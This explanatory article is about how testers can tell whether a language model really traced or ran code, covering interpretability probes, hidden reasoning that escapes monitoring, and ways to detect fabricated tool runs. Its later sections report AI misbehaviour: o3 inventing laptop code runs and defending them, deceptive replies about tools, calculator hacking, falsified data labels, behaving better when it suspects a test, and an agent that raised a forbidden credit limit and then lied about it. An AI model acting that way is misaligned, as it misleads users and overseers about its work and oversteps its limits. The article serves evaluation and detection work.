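The last-digit path relies on sums of single digits that the model has memorised, much as people do. But it uses them to work out sums that the model may not have seen before. The feature for 6 + 9 was also active in text with no plus sign, such as references to the journal *Polymer*, where it helped the model predict the year from the volume number. When the researchers replaced it with the feature for 9 + 9, the prediction changed from 1995 to 1998, as we would expect if the feature supplies the last digit.

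When the researchers asked the model how it had got 95, it replied that it had added 6 and 9 to get 15, carried the 1 and then added the tens. The circuit they had traced does not work that way. According to Anthropic, the model learned to explain addition from explanations that people wrote, but learned to do addition separately, without being shown how. For the same reason, a model's statement that it followed a loop step by step may not describe what it did.

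A model's explanation of its work is sometimes accurate. When Claude wrote out steps to find the square root of 0.64, the researchers found features for the intermediate step it described, the square root of 64. When it had to find the cosine of a large number, it sometimes claimed to have done a calculation, but the researchers found no sign of it in the network. When given a hint about the answer, it sometimes worked backwards and wrote steps that led to the hinted value. Failing to find a calculation is weaker evidence than finding one, because by Anthropic's estimate the method captures only a fraction of the model's computation.

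In *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*, Kantamneni and Tegmark found that three mid-sized models represent numbers along a helix, a curve that circles as it advances. They propose that the models add with a single "Clock" algorithm, which works like moving the hand of a clock. On a dial numbered 0 to 9, moving 6 places from 0 and then 9 more ends at 5, the last digit of the sum. Such a dial could be another description of Anthropic's last-digit path, though the two studies examined different models.

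Other work finds rules of thumb, or a collection of special cases, where one might expect a general method. According to Baeumel, van Genabith and Ostermann (2025), in *The Lookahead Limitation*, language models decide whether to carry by looking only one digit ahead. This matters because a model writes the leading digit first, before it has dealt with the digits to its right. These two sums show where the rule works and where it breaks down:

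- For 186 + 257, the tens are 8 and 5. They add up to 13, so the hundreds digit must go up by one whatever the last digits are. The rule gives the right first digit of 443.
- For 186 + 217, the tens are 8 and 1. They add up to 9, so everything depends on whether 6 and 7 produce a carry. They do, and the sum is 403. A model that doesn't look that far may start with a 3.

If a model assumes no carry whenever the next pair of digits adds up to 9, it gets the first digit wrong in only about one in 22 random sums of this length, so ordinary accuracy scores would hardly reveal the problem. The problem becomes more serious when a program adds several numbers at once, and Baeumel and colleagues found that the models fail where one digit of lookahead is not enough.

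Longer cascades are rarer still. *Increasing Trust in Language Models through the Reuse of Verified Circuits* (2024) gives the example of 55555 + 44445, where a carry runs through every digit, as happens in about 0.002 percent of five-digit sums. The paper's small model was built to handle every known edge case, and it turned out to have a specific circuit for each.

Whether a model uses one algorithm or a set of special cases matters more to a tester when the model is wrong than when it is right. A model that adds by rules of thumb is still computing, and it may be following the program line by line. But its mistakes will cluster on certain numbers, so a failure on a matched pair may come from a difficult carry in one of the two programs. Checking both programs for long chains of carries before the test rules out that explanation.

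### Looking for a variable inside the network

Anyone who has a model's weights can look for a program's intermediate values in its activations. Take this program:

```python
a = 7
b = a + 5
c = b * 3
print(c - a)
```

It prints 29, and on the way `b` is 12. To find out whether a model works out `b` when it answers directly, a researcher could proceed as follows:

1. Write several thousand versions with different numbers in place of 7 and 5, and give them to the model with written reasoning off.
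2. Record the activations of one layer at the last token of each prompt.
3. Use most of these records to train a probe, a small separate model that predicts `b` from the activations.
4. Test the probe on the remaining versions.

If the probe predicts `b` well, the activations contain information about `b`, but they may not contain `b` itself. The two numbers that add up to `b` are both in the prompt, and even a very simple probe can add two numbers. If the activations hold 7 and 5 separately, the probe may be doing the addition. Training the same probe on an earlier layer is a useful comparison, because a value that the model computes should become easier to read at some later layer.

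A value can also be present without affecting the answer. Maltoni and Ferrara mention the common criticism that probes may reveal correlations rather than causes. The model might work out `b` but get its answer another way. If the program is famous, the model might have memorised the intermediate values along with the output.

To test whether the model uses the value of `b`, the researcher alters the activations so that they represent 15 instead of 12, leaves everything else alone and lets the model finish. If the model uses `b`, then `c` becomes 45 and the answer becomes 38. An answer of 35 would mean that the alteration had also changed `a` to 10. If the model still answers 29, it either doesn't use that copy of `b` or has another one.

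Anthropic's researchers asked Claude for the capital of the state that contains Dallas. Claude activated features for Texas and then answered Austin. When the researchers replaced the Texas features with those for California, the answer changed to Sacramento. Claude was evidently using the state as an intermediate step without writing it down.

They also traced a line of code. Given the start of a Python test, `assert (4 + 5) * 3 ==`, Claude correctly continued with 27. The features for 4 + 5 pushed it towards writing 9, but because a multiplication followed, these features also activated a circuit that used the 9 as an intermediate result. Like the value of `b` in the program above, the 9 is a result that the model needs but doesn't write. This evidence comes from tracing connections, so it is less direct than the evidence from the Dallas experiment.

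A related method, amnesic probing, removes a piece of information from the activations and tests whether the model gets worse at the task. Maltoni and Ferrara used it on their arithmetic networks to support the claim that the networks depend on the sizes of the numbers.

Interventions also have weaknesses. In one of Anthropic's experiments, the researchers had to raise a feature to six times its natural strength before the answer changed, and a network pushed that far may behave in ways it otherwise wouldn't. The work is slow, too. In 2025, it took a few hours to understand the circuits for a prompt of a few dozen words, and a loop with a thousand passes is a much larger problem. Finally, the method requires access to the network, which only the developer has for most commercial models.

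When a model correctly reports the outputs of both a familiar program and an altered version of it, changing an activation could help show whether it recalled the familiar output. A researcher could change the activation that represents the same intermediate value in each program. If the model's answer for the altered program changes as predicted but its answer for the familiar program does not change, recall is the better explanation for the familiar answer.

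### Unwritten reasoning in recent models

Testers now have much less reason to assume that a model can do only short calculations without written working. In December 2026, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) published *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor*, whose tests included maths problems that models had to solve without writing out any steps. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved problems that would take a strong competition student about 40 minutes, according to 凤凰网科技's *AI学会"心算"还能躲监控？* (2026), a Chinese news report on the findings. The earlier models AISI tested managed problems of about 6 minutes at most. Both times are estimates of the problems' difficulty.

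*Estimating GPT-6 Astra's no-CoT Time Horizon* also supports this, using a broader set of tasks. It estimates how long a task must take a human before the model, without written reasoning, fails half the time. For Astra, this is probably 15 to 40 minutes, though it could be anywhere from 8 minutes to an hour because the model solved nearly every task in the set. The same forecasters had predicted, using data up to April 2026, that models might pass 7 minutes by 2028.

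Astra improved most clearly on tasks with many dependent steps, such as computing hashes and following chains of look-ups. These tasks resemble tracing a program more than most maths problems do, and they should be hardest for a fixed stack of layers. In *Hillclimbing perplexity is bad for chain-of-thought monitorability*, draganover (2026) cites a news report that Astra is a looped model, which would help explain the gain.

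OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (Wang et al., November 2026) found that models reason better without written steps when their initial training has made them better at predicting text. Some architecture changes also help. Since better text prediction is a main aim of initial training, models will probably keep getting better at reasoning without written steps.

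It is hard to infer from 40 minutes of competition maths how well a model can predict a program's output. A difficult maths problem may need one good idea and a few steps, while a routine loop may need hundreds of steps that each depend on the last. To learn how far the newer ability extends to code, a tester could give Astra the checkpoint benchmark's questions about values inside a loop. GPT-5.6 Sol got most of these wrong with reasoning off.

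A reply without written steps was a fair sign of a shortcut in GPT-3.5-Turbo's sorted lists, but it is much weaker evidence of one in a model like Astra. Testing with altered programs still helps, because a model can't get the new output by recalling the original one.

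## Claims to have run code that was never run

Altering a program can rule out a recalled answer, but the model may still have gotten the output by actually running the code. Many models can now execute code with a tool, and users often have only the model's own report of whether it did. Sometimes the model reports a fabricated run, claiming to have executed code that it never ran.

A model can falsely claim to have run code and still give the correct answer. Suppose a model without tools gives 7366967 for the Fibonacci program that starts from 3 and 7, and adds that it ran the code in Python. A complete log from the software around the model can show whether a tool ran, but finding out how the network produced the answer without one requires altered programs and the other tests described so far.

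### What a tool record contains

When a model calls a tool, the surrounding software can record the request and the result. Formats vary, but the record of one call might look like this:

```json
{
  "call_id": "17",
  "tool": "python",
  "code": "import random; random.seed(42); print(random.random())",
  "started": "2026-12-04T10:15:02Z",
  "exit_code": 0,
  "stdout": "0.6394267984578837",
  "stderr": ""
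}
```

The model chose the tool and wrote the code. The software added everything else: an ID number for the call, the start time, the printed output, any error messages, and an exit code, where 0 normally means the program finished without an error.

A model can write a detailed account of running code, including a believable start time, without calling any tool. But writing that account doesn't add an entry to a log kept by other software.

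Invented tool results can be hard to spot. In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (2026), Williams, Sheahan and colleagues at OpenAI had a language model simulate the tool responses in coding sessions. A judge based on GPT-5.4 saw a real session and a simulated one and had to pick the real one. It wrongly chose the simulated session 11.6 percent of the time when the simulator had no help, and 49.5 percent of the time, close to chance, when the simulator could use the original session, the codebase and other aids. The aided simulator could actually execute some commands, so not all of its responses were invented. But a user normally has no real output to compare with, so a cruder imitation might be enough to fool them.

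A log is good evidence that code ran only if the model can't write to it. Coding agents can create files, so a file called `results.log` in the project folder may contain whatever the agent put there. The log also has to cover every tool and include the content of each request. Williams and colleagues describe a behavior they call calculator hacking, which appeared with GPT-5.1. The model used its browser tool to do arithmetic while behaving as though it had searched the web. A log of only Python calls would omit this, and a log of only tool names would make it look like a search.

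### The laptop that o3 didn't have

In April 2025, the nonprofit research lab Transluce published *Investigating truthfulness in a pre-release o3 model*, the best-known study of fabricated code runs. The researchers tested an early version of OpenAI's reasoning model o3 with no tool for running code. Human testers and an AI agent generated over 1,000 conversations with the model, and the researchers searched the transcripts for false claims with help from another AI system.

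In 71 transcripts, o3 claimed to have run code on a laptop outside ChatGPT. It also invented details about the system, in one case claiming it was a 2021 MacBook Pro. When users challenged the claim, o3 often defended it. In one conversation, it gave a number and said it had generated it with Python and tested that it was prime. When the user pointed out that the number wasn't prime, o3 attributed the error to a copying mistake.

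The 71 transcripts don't show how often false claims occur in ordinary use, because the testers were looking for them and steered conversations towards them. The count also covers only claims about a laptop, not every fabricated run, but readers can tell that these claims were false without a log.

Other claims became harder to judge once o3 came out. According to OpenAI's system card for o3, a report on the model's safety tests that also dates from April 2025, the released model can use Python while it reasons. A claim such as "I ran this in Python" could then be true, and its wording doesn't show whether it is.

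### Why models invent runs

Transluce suggested several causes, which could all be true. One is that the model may be imitating programmers whose posts it was trained on. When they share code online, they often mention that they ran it, and sometimes on what type of computer. The laptop claim fits this explanation well, as does one user's complaint that o3 claimed to have needed a whole weekend to read some documents, when it had taken 36 seconds. That claim made the model look slower than it was, so it is hard to see what reward could have encouraged it.

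Reinforcement learning is another possible cause. If a grader prefers answers that sound well checked but can't tell whether the model checked them, training will favour false claims of checking. OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* (2025) accepts that models can learn to trick fallible graders in this way. Transluce found that false claims of using a code tool were more common in OpenAI's o-series models, which had much more of this training, than in its GPT models. This suggests that the training may contribute, but the two families also differed in other ways.

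A model may also have learned to solve problems with tools that it lacks during testing. According to the GPT-5 system card, earlier models made up information when a tool was unreliable. This could explain a false claim to have used Python, but it is a poor explanation for a false claim to have used a MacBook.

o3 may have defended its false claims because it could no longer see its earlier reasoning. At the time, OpenAI's reasoning models lost access to that reasoning when the user sent a new message. If a user asked how o3 had got a number, the model could see its claim to have run code but not the reasoning that came before it, so it had to make up the rest of the explanation. This wouldn't explain why o3 made the claim in the first place. A model's account of its own work can also be wrong when no reasoning has been removed, as with Claude's description of how it adds.

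OpenAI trained GPT-5 on tasks that were partly or entirely impossible, such as coding without the necessary network access or answering questions with a search tool that returned errors, and rewarded it for admitting that it couldn't finish. GPT-5 then misled users much less often than o3 in similar tests. Rewards can therefore probably reduce the behaviour, whatever started it, although GPT-5 was a new model with many other changes.

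### Whether the problem has shrunk

For OpenAI's models, it probably has, though not steadily. The company has published the following figures on false claims about tools and finished work:

| What OpenAI measured | Earlier model | Later model |
|---|---|---|
| Deceptive replies on coding tasks with an obstacle | o3: 47% | GPT-5: 17% |
| Deceptive replies when browsing tools were broken | o3: 61% | GPT-5: 11% |
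| Replies flagged for any deception in typical ChatGPT conversations | o3: about 4.8% | GPT-5: about 2.1% |
| ChatGPT replies that misstated or invented tool results | GPT-5.2: 0.07% | GPT-5.4: 0.21% |
| Misleading final reports on coding tasks | GPT-5.6 Sol: four times Astra's rate | GPT-6 Astra: no figure in the text |
| Failing to mention that the search tool was unavailable | GPT-5.6 Sol: ten times Astra's rate | GPT-6 Astra: no figure in the text |

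(The GPT-5 figures are for the reasoning version.)

The first two tests closely resemble the situations in which GPT-5 had learned to admit failure, so they may overstate its honesty elsewhere. The third row, which comes from ordinary conversations, is a useful check and shows a smaller fall. A monitoring model read the reasoning behind each reply and flagged those it judged deceptive. On labelled conversations, 81 percent of its flags were right and it caught 84 percent of the deception. Deception is rarer in ordinary use, so a larger share of the flags there could be false alarms.

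The fourth row shows the opposite trend. Williams and colleagues counted 65.0 such replies per 100,000 for GPT-5.2 and 206.8 for GPT-5.4, more than three times as many. Any increase in requests for work that needs tools is probably not the main reason. Before they looked at the GPT-5.4 figure, the researchers had GPT-5.4 answer messages from GPT-5.2's conversations, and the rate was 198.2. False claims to have finished work barely changed, at 256.0 and 259.1 per 100,000. Claims of first-hand experience in the physical world, which would include owning a laptop, fell from 49.0 to 34.5.

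Later models also falsely claimed to have computed results. Forkast, a news outlet, cites an example from the GPT-5.6 Sol system card in which the model updated a research draft to say it had computed and verified an equation when it had not.

The last two rows come from OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026). The coding test counts false reports of completed actions, tool access, checks and background work. The search test gives the model a question that would normally need a search, disables the search tool, and counts replies that don't mention the problem. OpenAI chose the coding tasks because they tend to provoke dishonesty, and ran both tests without the standard instructions its products use to discourage dishonesty.

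Ratios alone don't show how common the problem still is, since a fall from 40 percent to 10 percent and a fall from 4 percent to 1 percent are both fourfold. Multiplying the fall from o3 to GPT-5 by the fall from GPT-5.6 to GPT-6 doesn't give a total either, because OpenAI changed the tests and the rates could rise in between, as one did.

Astra may also behave better when it suspects a test. OpenAI includes results from Apollo Research, which tests models for deception. In one of Apollo's simulated research tasks, Astra falsified data labels in 17 of 10,000 runs, compared with 36 of 100 for GPT-5.6 Sol. But in 50.6 percent of Apollo's samples at the highest reasoning setting, Astra mentioned that it might be in a test. Apollo had only three days for its tests and doesn't regard the low rates of misbehaviour as substantial evidence about the model either way.

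### Challenge values

A user who can't see any logs can ask for a value that a computer produces easily and nobody has published. This program makes one:

```python
import hashlib, secrets

text = secrets.token_hex(16)
value = text.encode()
for _ in range(1):
    value = hashlib.sha256(value).digest()
print(text)
print(value.hex())
```

The first printed line is a random string of 32 characters. The second is its SHA-256 hash, a fingerprint of 64 hexadecimal digits that a fixed procedure computes from the string. The user sends the model the string and asks for its hash, but keeps the printed hash private. The string has to be new and the user has to choose it, because a model could recall a hash that has already been published. The hash of "hello", for example, starts with 2cf24dba and appears in many tutorials.

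A random number generator with an unusual seed can also help test whether a model ran the code. After `random.seed(42)`, Python's first random number is 0.6394267984578837. Programmers use 42 so often that a model could easily recall this value, so a correct answer is not evidence that it ran the code. A model that answers 0.3745401188473625 has given another published value, the first number from NumPy's older generator with the same seed. A nine-digit seed that the user makes up is very unlikely to have a published result.

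A wrong hash can also help show whether the model ran the code. If the model made the hash up, about 4 of the 64 digits will match the real one by chance. If 62 match, the model almost certainly computed the hash and then miscopied two digits. A hash that matches no better than chance may still come from a real run on slightly different input. For example, `echo` normally adds a line break to the end of a string, which changes the whole hash. The user can hash the string with a line break and see whether the result matches the model's reply.

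### What a model can work out by hand

If a model gives the correct hash of a new string, it didn't recall or guess the answer. This proves that it ran the code only if it couldn't have worked out the hash in writing, which is no longer a safe assumption.

SHA-256 processes a string of this length in 64 rounds of additions, rotations and simple logical operations on 32-bit numbers. That comes to about 2,300 operations, 600 of which are additions. If a model gets each operation right 99.9 percent of the time and its errors are independent, it has about a 10 percent chance of getting the whole hash right. At 99.99 percent accuracy per operation, the chance is 79 percent.

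Some models may already be reliable enough to calculate a hash without running code. In Sinha and colleagues' 2025 tests, GPT-5 could usually add more than 2,000 numbers in one turn. Hashing is harder because the numbers are larger and an early mistake ruins nearly all the digits of the result. The models that Abdollahi and colleagues tested that year sometimes made mistakes even on MD5, an older and simpler hash. Models have improved a great deal since then, and a full calculation would probably take tens of thousands of tokens, which is feasible for a model that reasons at length. Users can't always prevent such a calculation by turning reasoning off, because OpenAI currently has no plans to offer Astra without it.

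Seeded random numbers are harder to work out by hand than a hash. Python's generator fills a table of 624 numbers before it produces anything, and setting up the table for a nine-digit seed takes 1,870 multiplications of large numbers, each depending on the one before. The models that Gu and colleagues tested had trouble with large multiplications, so a correct first number after an unusual seed is better evidence of a real run than a single hash, though it isn't proof.

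The simplest remedy is to make the calculation far too long to write out. Changing `range(1)` to `range(1_000_000)` in the program above makes it hash a million times, each time using the previous result as input. A computer does this in about a second. A model without a tool would have to carry out more than two billion operations, because no known formula skips the intermediate hashes. A correct reply therefore shows that a computer ran the calculation.

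A user with no way to run Python can ask for something that is hard to find but easy to check. For example, the user can send a random string and ask for a number that, when appended to the string, gives a hash starting with five zeros. Finding such a number takes about a million attempts on average, but the user can check it in one step with an online hash calculator.

Passing the challenge shows only that the model could run code at the time. The model may still have made up the output of the program the user cares about.

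### Real runs that give the wrong answer

The opposite error is to trust an answer because a tool really ran, when the tool may have executed the wrong code. Suppose a user asks what the Java program from the overflow tests returns for f(47). The model has only a Python tool, so it translates the program, runs it and gets the unwrapped 2971215073 instead of −1323752223. The model's statement that it ran the code is almost true, but the answer is wrong. Similar mistakes can happen when a model tidies up a buggy sorting routine before running it, uses a different input, or runs a program that just returns a stored constant.

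A model can also run the right code and misreport the result. Apollo Research's *Apollo’s GPT-5 evaluations (for OpenAI’s system card)* describes a test for this, in which a model uses one tool to take measurements and another to report them to an auditor. A tester can compare the two records directly. Across all 24 of Apollo's test environments, including this one, the rate of covert actions averaged 5.12 percent for o3 and 2.46 percent for GPT-5. Williams and colleagues' count of invented tool results also includes misstated outputs from real calls.

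Sometimes a model misreports how it got its result. OpenAI's o3 card describes another of Apollo's tests, in which an agent had 100 computing credits, too few for its task, and was told not to change the limit. The agent raised the limit to 500 and completed the task. When a system administrator asked about this, the agent said it had stayed within the original limit.

A rerun catches these errors if the tester uses the exact program, input and conditions that the user asked for. With only 100 credits, for instance, the agent's task would have failed. For the Java program, suppose that the model claims to have run the code. Comparing the rerun with the log and the model's report gives these cases:

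| Rerun of the requested program | Output in the log | Model's report | Explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| −1323752223 | −1323752223 | −1323752223 | Real run, correctly reported |
| −1323752223 | 2971215073 | 2971215073 | Real run of the wrong code |
| −1323752223 | −1323752223 | 2971215073 | Real run, misreported |
| −1323752223 | No entry | −1323752223 | Fabricated run with the right answer |
| −1323752223 | No entry | 2971215073 | Fabricated run with a wrong answer |

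Without the log, a tester who reruns the program can still find every wrong answer in the table, but can't tell which of the three causes produced each one. The tester also can't detect the fabricated run with the right answer, because a rerun doesn't show whether the model ran the code. The tester should also compare the code in the log with the requested program, since a different program can print the same output by coincidence.

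Some programs give different results each time they run. They may use the current time or unseeded random numbers, and Python can print a set of words in a different order on every run. Before concluding that a model misreported a result, the tester should run the program several times and see whether its output changes.
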